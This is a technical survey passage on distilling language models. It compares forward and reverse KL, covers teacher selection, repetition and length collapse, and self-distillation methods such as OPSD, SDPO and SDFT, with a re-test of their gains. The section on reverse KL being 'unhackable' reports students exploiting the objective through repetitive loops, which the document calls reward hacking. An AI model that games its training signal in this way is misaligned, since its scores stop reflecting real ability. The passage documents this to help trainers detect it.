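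*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced a simpler version, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). It trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in the student's text, ignoring how each token affects the ones after it. The trainer can choose any divergence and any mix of student-written and fixed text. The experiments used T5 students with 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On arithmetic problems, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written text once that share exceeded a quarter. In summarization, GKD with 5% of the documents and no human summaries beat conventional distillation with all the documents and their human summaries.

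The method became widely known in 2025. Thinking Machines reproduces figures from the Qwen3 technical report in which an off-policy distilled model solved 55.0% of AIME 2024. Applied separately to that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the GPU time. Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to take its own fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. Its version scores only the tokens the student wrote and ignores how each token affects later ones. Including those later effects had brought no improvement.

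### Alternatives the student almost never writes

The weight on one token contains no information about which other token the teacher would have preferred. When the student writes 28, the weight of −6.4 pushes that token's logit down by 6.4 × 0.4 ≈ 2.6. The other logits rise by the same total, split in proportion to the student's probabilities. The correct answer, 29, has a probability of 0.2 and gets half of the rise, while the other wrong answers, with a combined probability of 0.2, get the rest. The teacher's high probability for 29 has an effect only when another rollout contains 29. If the teacher gives it 0.95, its weight there is ln(0.95/0.2) ≈ +1.6.

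This works well enough when the student writes 29 in one in five rollouts. If the student gave 29 a probability of 0.0001, it would write 29 once in 10,000 attempts, and each penalty on 28 would raise the logit of 29 by only about 0.0006.

Comparing the full distributions removes the wait for a lucky sample, but with reverse KL it leaves most of the problem. The exact push on the logit of token a is

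Reverse KL: π(a) [log(q(a)/π(a)) + KL(π ‖ q)]

Forward KL: q(a) − π(a)

Suppose the student gives token 28 a probability of 0.6 and token 29 only 0.0001, while the teacher gives them 0.001 and 0.95. In both cases, token 27 gets the rest. Reverse KL pushes the logit of 29 up by about 0.0014 and forward KL by 0.95, nearly 700 times as much. The difference comes from the factor π(a), the student's probability for the token, in the reverse KL gradient. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) identifies the same factor as the reason a token with near-zero student probability hardly moves, even when the update points in the right direction.

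Full distributions also take far more memory, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. A common compromise is to compare only the student's k most likely tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested k = 1, 4, 16 and 64 with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and teacher. Scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as using the larger sets, while k = 1, which always uses the student's most likely token, was clearly worse. But the test was a favorable case because the student's most likely tokens seldom left out one it needed. From the start, about 72% of its top 16 tokens were also in the teacher's top 16, and these shared tokens accounted for 97 to 99% of the probability.

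The log-ratio's other weakness is that it ignores the absolute size of the probabilities. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives the example of one token with a probability of 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher, and another with 0.0001 and 0.001. Both get a weight of 2.3, although the second token is very unlikely under both models. A token with a teacher probability near zero can also get a huge negative weight. *SAVOR* (2026) describes a remedy that replaces the teacher's probability with a mixture of the teacher's and the student's. With equal shares, no weight can fall below ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and the weight on 28 shrinks from −6.4 to roughly that limit.

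### Forward or reverse KL

If reverse KL barely raises the probability of unlikely tokens, it should be poor at teaching facts, since a student that doesn't know a fact gives the right answer almost no probability. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with invented facts in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could not work out an entry it hadn't memorized. The students learned 20 tables and how to apply them one after another.

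One teacher had learned five more tables. Another had learned only the original 20, plus branching calculations, which require keeping an intermediate result and combining it with another later. The researchers distilled each teacher into students from three model families, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using student rollouts and reverse KL. The branching skill transferred well. Students averaged 79.1% on branching patterns absent from all training, compared with 0.7% when the "teacher" was a copy of the untrained student. The new tables mostly didn't transfer, with 13.1% accuracy on single lookups and 0.5% on chains of them. In one of these chains, the student followed the format perfectly but filled in wrong values, such as 0135 for 8135.

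Tang and Yang then varied the divergence and the source of the text separately on two of the models. On student-written text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised single-lookup accuracy from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Forward KL on teacher-written text did about as well, so lookup accuracy depended on the divergence rather than on who wrote the text. For the branching skill, student-written text made correct solutions more probable than teacher-written text did in all four comparisons, and gave higher accuracy in three. It probably helps by reducing exposure bias, since the student can go wrong at many points in a multistep calculation.

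A check on real questions gave a similar result, but it is weaker evidence. A teacher model trained on 809 facts from 2026 scored 84.55% on them, while its student fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. A mathematics teacher model raised its student from 17.41% to 23.88%, or 13 more problems out of 201. The researchers tried only reverse KL here, so the check doesn't show that forward KL would have taught the facts. The paper's title is also broader than its results, because on-policy distillation with forward KL did teach new facts elsewhere in the paper.

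*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The teacher had records of earlier attempts in its prompt, and the student had to do as well without them. Forward KL on teacher-written text recovered 96.7% and 98.4% of the benefit on two tasks, while reverse KL on student-written text recovered 9.1% and 0.4%. The researchers suspect that the student rarely made the good decisions that the records made possible, so its rollouts contained nothing for the teacher to reinforce. Because the two methods differed in both the text and the divergence, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

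Reverse KL can give better immediate results than forward KL when the student already has the necessary knowledge. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained on short student-written text scored 42.65% on a set of competition problems with reverse KL and 34.31% with forward KL. But reverse KL narrows the range of outputs the student considers, which hurts subsequent reinforcement learning. After distillation on longer text, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning with GRPO, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%.

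The best divergence also depends on the task. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* found that reverse KL worked much better for general instruction tuning and that intermediate divergences worked best for translation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that forward KL gave higher scores on science questions graded against written criteria. Combining forward and reverse KL may avoid the need to choose between them. Tang and Yang used an existing method called ToDi to weight the two separately for each token, and Qwen3-4B reached 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on branching, better than with either divergence alone.

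### Choosing a teacher

As with written demonstrations, a higher benchmark score does not make a model a better teacher. Li and colleagues distilled two teachers into R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The first teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning, and distillation closed more than 80% of the performance gap between student and teacher. The second, R1-Distill-7B, was larger and slightly better at mathematics than the first, but the student did not improve with it.

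They also reversed the experiment, with JustRL-1.5B as the student. Distilling from its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, erased what it had gained from reinforcement learning, as expected. Distilling from R1-Distill-7B had almost exactly the same effect, although this teacher scored higher than the student. The two R1-Distill models had learned from the same data and apparently gave similar probabilities on the student's text, and this similarity determined the result, rather than the difference in their scores.

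A 7-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains in the same student, so size alone was not the obstacle. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs to reason in a similar way to the student and have some ability that the student's own training did not provide. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned more from a teacher trained with GRPO directly from a base model than from Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, though the two teachers' scores were broadly comparable. Thinking Machines similarly found Qwen3-8B a slightly better teacher than Qwen3-32B for its 8-billion-parameter student.

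With the failed teacher, the average weight of a correct rollout exceeded that of an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. A trainer therefore can't pick a teacher by checking whether its scores separate good answers from bad ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the teacher failed because the weights at different positions pulled the parameters in conflicting directions and canceled out, but they didn't test this.

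A short trial run is more informative. In the successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose steadily, from 72% to 91% in one case. In the failing runs, it stayed flat from the start.

### Preparing the student and its rollouts

The teacher can only score text that the student generates, so the student should already generate text that is reasonably likely under the teacher before on-policy distillation begins. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. It scored higher after distillation than a student that skipped this step, and its training was more stable. The fine-tuned student had also received much more training in total, so the gain isn't due to the order of the stages alone. But there is an independent reason to fine-tune first, since fine-tuning can raise the probability of tokens that the student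 never samples and the teacher therefore can't score.

Using prompts similar to those in the teacher's post-training also helps. Switching to the teacher's prompt template, while keeping the mathematics problems the same, was enough to improve results. Training on problems from the teacher's post-training also helped, but it lowered the student's entropy considerably, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other problems.

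Rollouts can be cut short, because the teacher scores each token without needing a final answer. Li and colleagues tried limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000. Short rollouts gave too little to learn from, and runs with the two longest limits became unstable late in training. The instability began at the ends of responses and spread towards their beginnings. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that the largest disagreements between student and teacher come early in a response, so cutting rollouts short may lose little.

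Long rollouts cause trouble partly because a teacher becomes less useful after a long stretch of the student's reasoning. Li and colleagues cut off long student rollouts at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 0.02 higher after 16,000. All the rollouts had run past 16,000 tokens, so they probably included many in which the student was already lost.

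#### Training on a single prompt

On-policy distillation can work with very few different prompts. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on one randomly chosen problem, finding the limit of an expression with square and cube roots. The student generated 256 rollouts in each of 20 steps, 5,120 in total, and roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024.

Reinforcement learning on one prompt often leads a model to memorize the answer. In this experiment, training did not use the answer. The student worked through a single calculus problem differently in each rollout, and training compared every token with how the teacher would have continued. Those comparisons evidently covered general habits of reasoning. However, the result comes from one prompt and one pair of models, which differed little to begin with because the teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning. A teacher that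 was better because it knew more facts could hardly have passed them on through one calculus problem.

### Gains that need no teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, argue that much of the improvement may not come from the teacher. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, about half of the tokens had weights within 0.0001 of zero. Training only on the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probability worked about as well as training on all of them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still improved about as much when they dropped the teacher and gave each of those low-probability tokens a weight of −0.5. A fixed weight of 0.2 made the model collapse into gibberish within 40 steps.

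A refined version, which applied larger penalties where the student was more uncertain, used no teacher, answers or rewards. It reached 48.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.1% for distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 13.4% before training.

The choice of student limits how far this result generalizes. Qwen3-1.7B can reason at length before it answers, but Ding and Zhang had switched this mode off. With the mode on, the model scored 46.6% before this training. The penalties made responses longer and increased self-correction, so they probably brought back a skill the model had learned earlier. Gains were smaller for students without such a skill to recover. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, for example, rose from 54.5% to 61.9%.

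Tang and Yang's experiment shows that a skilled teacher can make a difference. On the same prompts, replacing a copy of the student with the teacher raised accuracy on new branching patterns from 0.7% to 79.1%. They did not try a fixed penalty, but one seems unlikely to teach a procedure that the student almost never carried out. Anyone who credits a teacher with an improvement should run a fixed penalty as a control, especially when the student is a reasoning model in its direct-answer mode.

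Ding and Zhang also report that teachers' scores are often wrong. They looked at the weight on the final answer in 500 correct and 500 incorrect rollouts. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, 20.4% of correct answers got a negative weight and 40.8% of incorrect ones got a positive weight, for an error rate of 30.6%. With a 235-billion-parameter teacher, the error rate was 50.6%, because nearly every answer, right or wrong, got a negative weight. Yet training only on the rollouts with misleading signs worked as well as training on all of them.

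However, the weights on the final answer are a poor measure of a teacher. In the pencil problem, the weight on the last 28 was −0.01 and could as easily have been +0.01, while the subtraction had already received −6.4. The signs of the final-answer weights made little difference to the students, but this may show only that final-answer tokens contribute little to the update, not that the scores on the reasoning were useless.

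### Growing length and repetition

On-policy distillation can fail when the student suddenly starts producing long, repetitive text. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in three student-teacher pairs. Training went well at first. Then, within about 30 steps and with no change to the teacher or the loss, nearly all rollouts began to hit the length limit, between 30 and 60% of them ended in repetition, and accuracy dropped sharply.

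The cause is that repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose the student has written "so the answer is 28" several times. A strong teacher might give the next repetition a probability of 0.999, where the student gives it 0.95. Each repeated token then gets a weight of about +0.05, and the update makes the loop more likely. This has little effect while loops are rare. After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up roughly 30% of the text, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of other tokens, so they dominated the updates and led to more loops.

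Two measurements detect the problem early:

- The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that hit the length limit before the student writes an end marker.
- The repetition rate is the share of long rollouts whose last 10,000 characters a standard compression program can shrink more than tenfold.

A sudden rise in the truncation rate is a warning sign, particularly if repetition rises at the same time. The rate can be high while training is still healthy, and for the smallest student it was already about 50% at that stage.

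Luo and colleagues stabilized training by adding a KL penalty towards the starting model and pairing each prompt's rollouts with a correct written solution. These measures raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.9% to 36.1%, and a 7-billion-parameter student's from 43.8% to 47.6%. In a separate test of the two measures, the penalty alone added 1.7 points and the written solutions added another 6.0. Without these measures, on-policy distillation did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on written solutions at both model sizes.

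Larger and newer students can have the same problem. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's outputs became longer, more repetitive and more often truncated, and that its scores fell. To counter this, the paper uses a similar penalty and leaves special tokens, such as end markers, out of the loss.

### The claim that reverse KL is "unhackable"

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. The claim has a good mathematical basis, since at any point in a text the student's average weight is −KL(π ‖ q), which is never above zero and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A learned reward has no such ceiling. The student in the earlier example could keep raising its reward by adding apologies, whereas a student that matches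 its teacher everywhere cannot raise its average weight any further.

Training measures the divergence between student and teacher only on text the student writes. The student can therefore lower the average divergence by shifting to text on which the two models agree, such as a phrase repeated in a loop. Gu and colleagues described the repeated phrases in MiniLLM as reward hacking. According to Song and Zheng, without MiniLLM's length correction or mixed sampling, the reverse KL could keep falling while the responses became repetitive, short or meaningless.

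The student and teacher can also agree because both are highly uncertain about the next token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) observed this when a 1-billion-parameter student learned to answer medical questions. Late in the student's responses, both models spread their probability almost evenly over many tokens. The forward KL there was low, and reverse KL would be too, because any divergence is close to zero when two distributions are nearly identical.

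The teacher can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. It gives "answer 28" a probability of 0.97 because it is predicting how a text with an error in it continues. Song and Zheng describe an experiment with image questions in which the teacher's preference shifted from the right answer to the student's wrong one as its context included more of the student's faulty reasoning. They also cite a constructed example in which the teacher earns a higher average reward than the student, yet moving the student a step towards the teacher lowers the student's reward.

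Reverse KL is therefore safe from exploitation at its optimum, but a small student of a large teacher never reaches that point. Short of it, KL can fall even as the model collapses. Trainers also need to track accuracy on held-out problems, entropy, truncation and repetition, and to read some of the longest rollouts.

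## Self-distillation with the answer in view

On-policy distillation usually needs a stronger model as the teacher, and the developers of the strongest models don't have one. Self-distillation uses the student as its own teacher. One copy of the model writes a response, and another copy scores it using its own probabilities. The scoring copy has extra material in its prompt, which researchers call privileged information, such as a worked solution or an error message that the first copy's prompt lacks.

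In STaR's rationalization step, the model uses the answer as a hint to write a new rationale. Self-distillation instead keeps the student's own rollout and uses the answer only to score it.

### The two objectives

Let c be the privileged information. Rationalization samples a response z with c in the prompt, keeps it if its answer is right, and fine-tunes the model to write it without c:

L = −E[1(z is right) Σₜ log π(zₜ | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁)], with z drawn from π(·|x, c)

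Self-distillation samples a response y without c and compares two next-token distributions at every position:

L = E[Σₜ D(π(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), π(·|x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁))], with y drawn from π(·|x)

D is a divergence, such as forward or reverse KL. The trainer holds fixed the distribution that depends on c, so the student moves towards the teacher. Without its filter, rationalization minimizes the forward KL divergence between the hinted and the unhinted model over whole responses. Self-distillation with reverse KL compares the same two distributions in the opposite direction. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) mixes the two methods by having the model write with the hint and training the student to match the hinted probabilities along that text.

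In the pencil problem, rationalization trains on "3×12=36, 36−7=29, answer 29", and the student's attempt ending in 28 plays no part. Self-distillation scores that attempt. Suppose the same model, with the answer 29 in its prompt, gives these probabilities:

| Token in the student's attempt | Without the answer | With the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, after "3×12=" | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
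| 28, after "36−7=" | 0.6 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| 28, after "answer" | 0.98 | 0.3 | −1.2 |

Rationalization and self-distillation make almost the same correction at the subtraction. Rationalization, like a written demonstration, pushes the logit of 29 up by 0.8 and that of 28 down by 0.6. If the teacher gives 29 a probability of 0.95, self-distillation with forward KL pushes the logit of 29 up by 0.75 and that of 28 down by 0.57.

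If the student makes a mistake, such as writing "3×12=35, 35−7=", self-distillation always trains on what comes next, but rationalization is unlikely ever to. The correct continuation is 28, but a model given the answer may assign 29 a higher probability, and the student would then learn false arithmetic that ends in the right number. A similar problem arises in the last row of the table. A separate teacher barely penalized "answer 28", because 28 follows from the line before. A teacher given the answer penalizes it, which pushes the student towards "36−7=28, answer 29".

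For an ideal teacher, the weights would have an exact meaning. By Bayes' rule,

π(yₜ | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(c | x, y₁…yₜ) / p(c | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If c is the statement that the final answer is 29, each token's weight is the change in the log-probability of reaching 29 when the student writes that token. Before the subtraction, the student had about a one in five chance of ending at 29. After writing 28 it has perhaps one in 100, so the weight on 28 is ln(0.01/0.2), or about −3.0. A process reward model is meant to estimate much the same quantity. A language model with an answer in its prompt instead predicts how a text containing that answer would continue, and only experiments can show how closely this matches the calculation above.

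### What the teacher sees

#### A reference solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem again in its own way. The teacher only scores the student's rollout and writes no solution of its own. The teacher's parameters stay frozen at their starting values. The student writes one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO uses eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

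The loss is forward KL over the whole vocabulary. On AIME 2025, forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, while reverse KL reached only 37.5%. The teacher and student differed far more on style words, such as "wait" and "therefore", than on mathematical ones, with an average KL of 0.85 against 0.14 for that model. Zhao and colleagues therefore cap how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss, which also prevented a collapse in accuracy.

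After 100 steps of OPSD, Qwen3-1.7B's average on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) had risen from 37.1% to 42.5%, while GRPO's best was 37.7%. The larger models gained much less. At 100 steps, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions scored 61.4% and 63.4%, below GRPO's best of 62.7% and 64.0%. OPSD beats GRPO at those sizes only if its best checkpoint is chosen separately for each benchmark, and then by less than a point.

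#### A successful attempt or an error message

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which needs no written solutions. The student attempts each problem several times. If an attempt succeeds, the trainer puts it in the teacher's prompt. If none succeeds, the prompt instead includes what the environment returned for the failed attempt, such as a runtime error or a failed test. If two of eight attempts at the pencil problem were correct, one of them would go into the prompt when the teacher scores the six wrong ones. On programming problems, the error message provides a signal even when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO gets none.

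Training worked better when the teacher's instructions left out the student's attempt, because including it biased the teacher towards what the student had written. The teacher also had to change slowly or not at all. When it shared the student's latest parameters, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49.3% with a teacher whose parameters were a moving average of the student's, and 48.8% with a frozen teacher.

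On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the weights in each rollout into one number, SDPO lost some of its lead but still beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself and not from its detail. SDPO's advantage was smaller on smaller models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

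#### A demonstration

Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) is for cases where there are demonstrations but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed it to add skills to a model one after another with less forgetting. The teacher is given an example response to the question, then asked to answer in its own words.

The paper's theoretical argument rests on the closed-form optimum from RLHF, in which the best policy is the current one multiplied by exp(r/β). Shenfeld and colleagues assume that showing the model a demonstration turns it into roughly this policy. The log-ratio between the model with the demonstration and the model without it then acts as the reward. To test the assumption, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a demonstration for each problem in a tool-use dataset. The model solved every problem, compared with 42% without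 demonstrations, and stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned one did (0.68 nats against 1.26). Each prompt contained a correct response to the same question, so the perfect score is not surprising, but the reasoning was also sound in the 50 traces that the researchers read.

On chemistry questions, SDFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion, but did worse than fine-tuning with 3 billion. It also taught new facts better. On questions about natural disasters in 2025, SDFT answered 89% fully correctly and fine-tuning 80%. On questions that used the facts indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. Tang and Yang found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL barely transfers facts. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with reverse KL but use forward KL because it worked better, which may explain the different results.

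The student can also learn to refer to material it never saw. Some SDFT students opened their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although their prompts included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

#### The attempt and its reward

SD-Zero, from He and colleagues, first fine-tunes the model on successful revisions of its own attempts, as described earlier. A frozen copy then serves as the teacher. It reads the student's whole attempt and a sentence that marks it as right or wrong, then scores the attempt token by token. The teacher gets no solution or demonstration, so in the pencil problem it is told that 28 is wrong but has to work out 29 itself.

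The second phase raised the average over eight benchmarks from 57.6% to 60.3% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 50.3% to 51.5% on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and it roughly halved response length. On Qwen, fine-tuning on filtered text contributed 7.8 points of SD-Zero's 10.5-point gain, and token-level scoring contributed the other 2.7. The second phase brought only marginal gains when applied to a model that had skipped the first.

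The table gives one headline result for each method, in percent.

| Method | Model and test | Before | Baseline | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | Qwen3-8B, three mathematics competitions | 61.8 | 64.0 (GRPO, best) | 63.4 (step 100), 64.8 (best) |
| SDPO | Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.9 | 41.2 (GRPO) | 48.8 |
| SDFT | Olmo-3-7B-Think, medical questions | 31.2 | 23.5 (fine-tuning) | 43.7 |
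| SD-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, eight benchmarks | 49.8 | 53.1 (GRPO) | 60.3 |

### Scoring compared with rationalizing

Two of these papers also trained on text that the hinted teacher wrote, which is close to rationalization. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the self-teacher's successful programs. This method reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 48.8% for SDPO, and needed twice as many generated responses.

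On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues tried both fine-tuning on the teacher's samples and matching the teacher's full probabilities along those samples. Both did better than fine-tuning on the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT. The comparison with probability matching is more informative because that method, like SDFT, learns from the same teacher's full distributions. The two differ mainly in whether the teacher or the student writes the training text, and using the student's text gave better results. Neither paper tested STaR itself, which retrains the original model in each round.

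### The October 2026 re-test

Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO and OPSD to test whether the methods' gains carry over to new problems and whether those gains come from the privileged information at all. They used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran each configuration with four random seeds.

#### New coding problems

In the original coding experiment, SDPO trained on every problem in LiveCodeBench v6 with half of each problem's tests hidden. The evaluation used the same problems with all their tests. Adhinarta and colleagues instead split the problems in half, trained on one half for 200 steps and tested on the other. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

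| Method and test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, new problems | +3.7 | +4.9 | +2.6 |
| SDPO, new problems | −2.5 | −0.5 | −9.9 |
| SDPO, training problems, hidden tests | +18.4 | +17.2 | +16.7 |
| SDPO, training problems, tests used in training | +23.1 | +22.5 | +18.3 |

SDPO made the models much better at the problems they had practiced but not at new ones. Hidden tests did not reveal this, because a program that passes half of a problem's tests usually passes the rest. With only about 65 new problems, a change of −0.5 is indistinguishable from no change, but Olmo's decline is far too large to dismiss as noise.

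The re-test did reproduce SDPO's original lead. After 80 steps, about the length of the original comparison, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models. With longer training, GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models at around step 160, but not on Olmo. The comparison with fine-tuning on the self-teacher's programs also used the training problems, so it has the same weakness.

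#### New subjects

The original evaluation held out test questions for science and tool use. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each of five domains and tested it on all five. On new questions from the training domain, SDPO and GRPO raised its score by similar amounts, from 49.6% to 66.1% and 67.0% respectively. SDPO learned faster early on and stayed clearly ahead in chemistry, while GRPO scored higher in tool use.

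Training on a science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Training on tool use instead raised it by 0.9 points with SDPO and lowered it by 2.1 points with GRPO. SDPO's losses may be partly due to its learning rate, which was ten times as high as GRPO's in these runs because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate.

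#### Taking the solution away

Unlike its student, OPSD's teacher is given a reference solution and has Qwen3's long-reasoning ("thinking") mode switched on. To separate the effects of these two differences, Adhinarta and colleagues gave the teacher the problem's own solution, a different problem's solution, or no solution, each with thinking on and off. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on the three competitions.

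| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher thinking, student tested with thinking | Teacher thinking, student tested without | Teacher not thinking, student tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| The problem's own | 65.0 | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 65.3 | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 | 19.1 |

With thinking on, the setting Zhao and colleagues had used to test their students, the students gained about two points regardless of what the teacher had read. With thinking off, they improved only when the teacher was in thinking mode, but then the gain was large. Across all models and settings, giving the teacher the problem's own solution produced the best average in only three of 18 cases, each time by less than a point.

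For the two smallest models, removing the solution did lower the student's score when the teacher used thinking and the student was tested without it. The score fell from 19.5% to 12.3% with 1.7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 34.4% with 4 billion. But using another problem's solution gave slightly higher scores than using the right one, at 22.1% and 46.1%. Evidently, having a worked solution in the prompt affected how those teachers scored the student's output, but the solution's content didn't matter.

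With thinking switched off, up to 69.9% of the trained students' responses contained the marker that ends a thinking passage, although the student had never opened one. The responses were also about three to six times as long as before training. OPSD had mostly taught the models to think in a mode meant for direct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions did this better, reaching 50.0% with Qwen3-8B.

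Olmo has no such switch, so the researchers used either the model itself or the separate Olmo-3-7B-Think as its teacher. The student started at 37.0%. With itself as the teacher, it reached 41.2% when the teacher was given the correct solution and 40.3% when it wasn't. With Olmo-3-7B-Think as the teacher, it reached 50.4% with the solution and 52.2% without it.

#### The direction of the update

If a self-teacher approximates the optimal policy that Shenfeld and colleagues assume, its gradient should point the same way as the policy gradient. For a small step of size η along a direction g, the average reward J on new problems changes by

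J(θ + ηg) − J(θ) ≈ η ∇J(θ) · g

The reward therefore rises only if g has a positive cosine similarity with ∇J. Adhinarta and colleagues ran each method with the learning rate set to zero, so that the model never changed, and averaged the method's gradients. They then compared each average with GRPO's gradient on held-out problems.

In mathematics, GRPO with thinking off had a positive similarity on all four Qwen3 models, from 0.018 to 0.166, though it was clearly above zero only on the two largest. All 24 OPSD variants were negative, from −0.205 to −0.067. In coding, the similarities were:

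| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.121 ± 0.011 | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.422 ± 0.091 |
| SDPO | −0.167 ± 0.063 | +0.013 ± 0.112 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's in every setting, but clearly negative only on Qwen3-8B. For Olmo in mathematics, alignment was slightly positive for both OPSD and GRPO, but within measurement error of zero.

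The self-distillation gradients were also much less noisy than GRPO's. Their noise, measured as the variance between seeds divided by the squared length of the average gradient, was at most 0.05, compared with about 2 to 4 for GRPO. Dense scoring does reduce noise, as its proponents say, but on most of these models the self-distillation gradients did not point towards higher reward.

These measurements test the theory better than they test the method's usefulness, because they describe only one small step from the untrained model. On Qwen3-8B, OPSD with a thinking teacher had a similarity of −0.160 but still raised accuracy with thinking turned off from 19.3% to 33.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning also had a negative similarity, −0.075, and raised accuracy more.

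Adhinarta and colleagues note that they tested only two model families and two recipes, and only on tasks with checkable answers. They did not test newer variants, such as contrastive ones or those that combine feedback from several rollouts. Their experiments also did not cover SDFT or SD-Zero.

### Which tokens the teacher penalizes

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, an ICML 2026 analysis of generated programs, found that a self-teacher's largest penalties rarely fell on the student's mistakes, where they could still be useful. The analysis located the position in each failed program where teacher and student disagreed most. The token at that position was judged to be the main cause of the failure in 1.1 to 8.9% of cases. In 45 to 71% of cases, the disagreement there was mainly about text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments.

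The same positions still had some influence on what followed. When the teacher finished the program from one of these positions, 13.3% of the results were correct. When the researchers replaced only the token there with the teacher's choice and let the student continue, 9.9% were correct. How much of that 9.9% is due to the replacement depends on how often the student would have succeeded by trying again from the same position. The paper suggests that SDPO may help more by steering the rest of the response than by correcting errors where they occur.

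Earlier evidence from SD-Zero, reported by He and colleagues, was more encouraging. In wrong attempts, most of the disagreement fell on a small share of the tokens, and in one worked example those tokens belonged to the faulty argument. But penalties can be concentrated on the wrong tokens, and a single example can't show how often they fall on the right ones.

### Shorter reasoning

A teacher with the answer in its prompt has little reason to check its work. Suppose the student writes "36−7=29. Wait, let me check: 29+7=36." A teacher with 29 in its prompt would probably not have stopped to check, so it gives "Wait" a low probability, and the student learns to check less. At test time the student doesn't have the answer, and checking might prevent a mistake such as writing 28.

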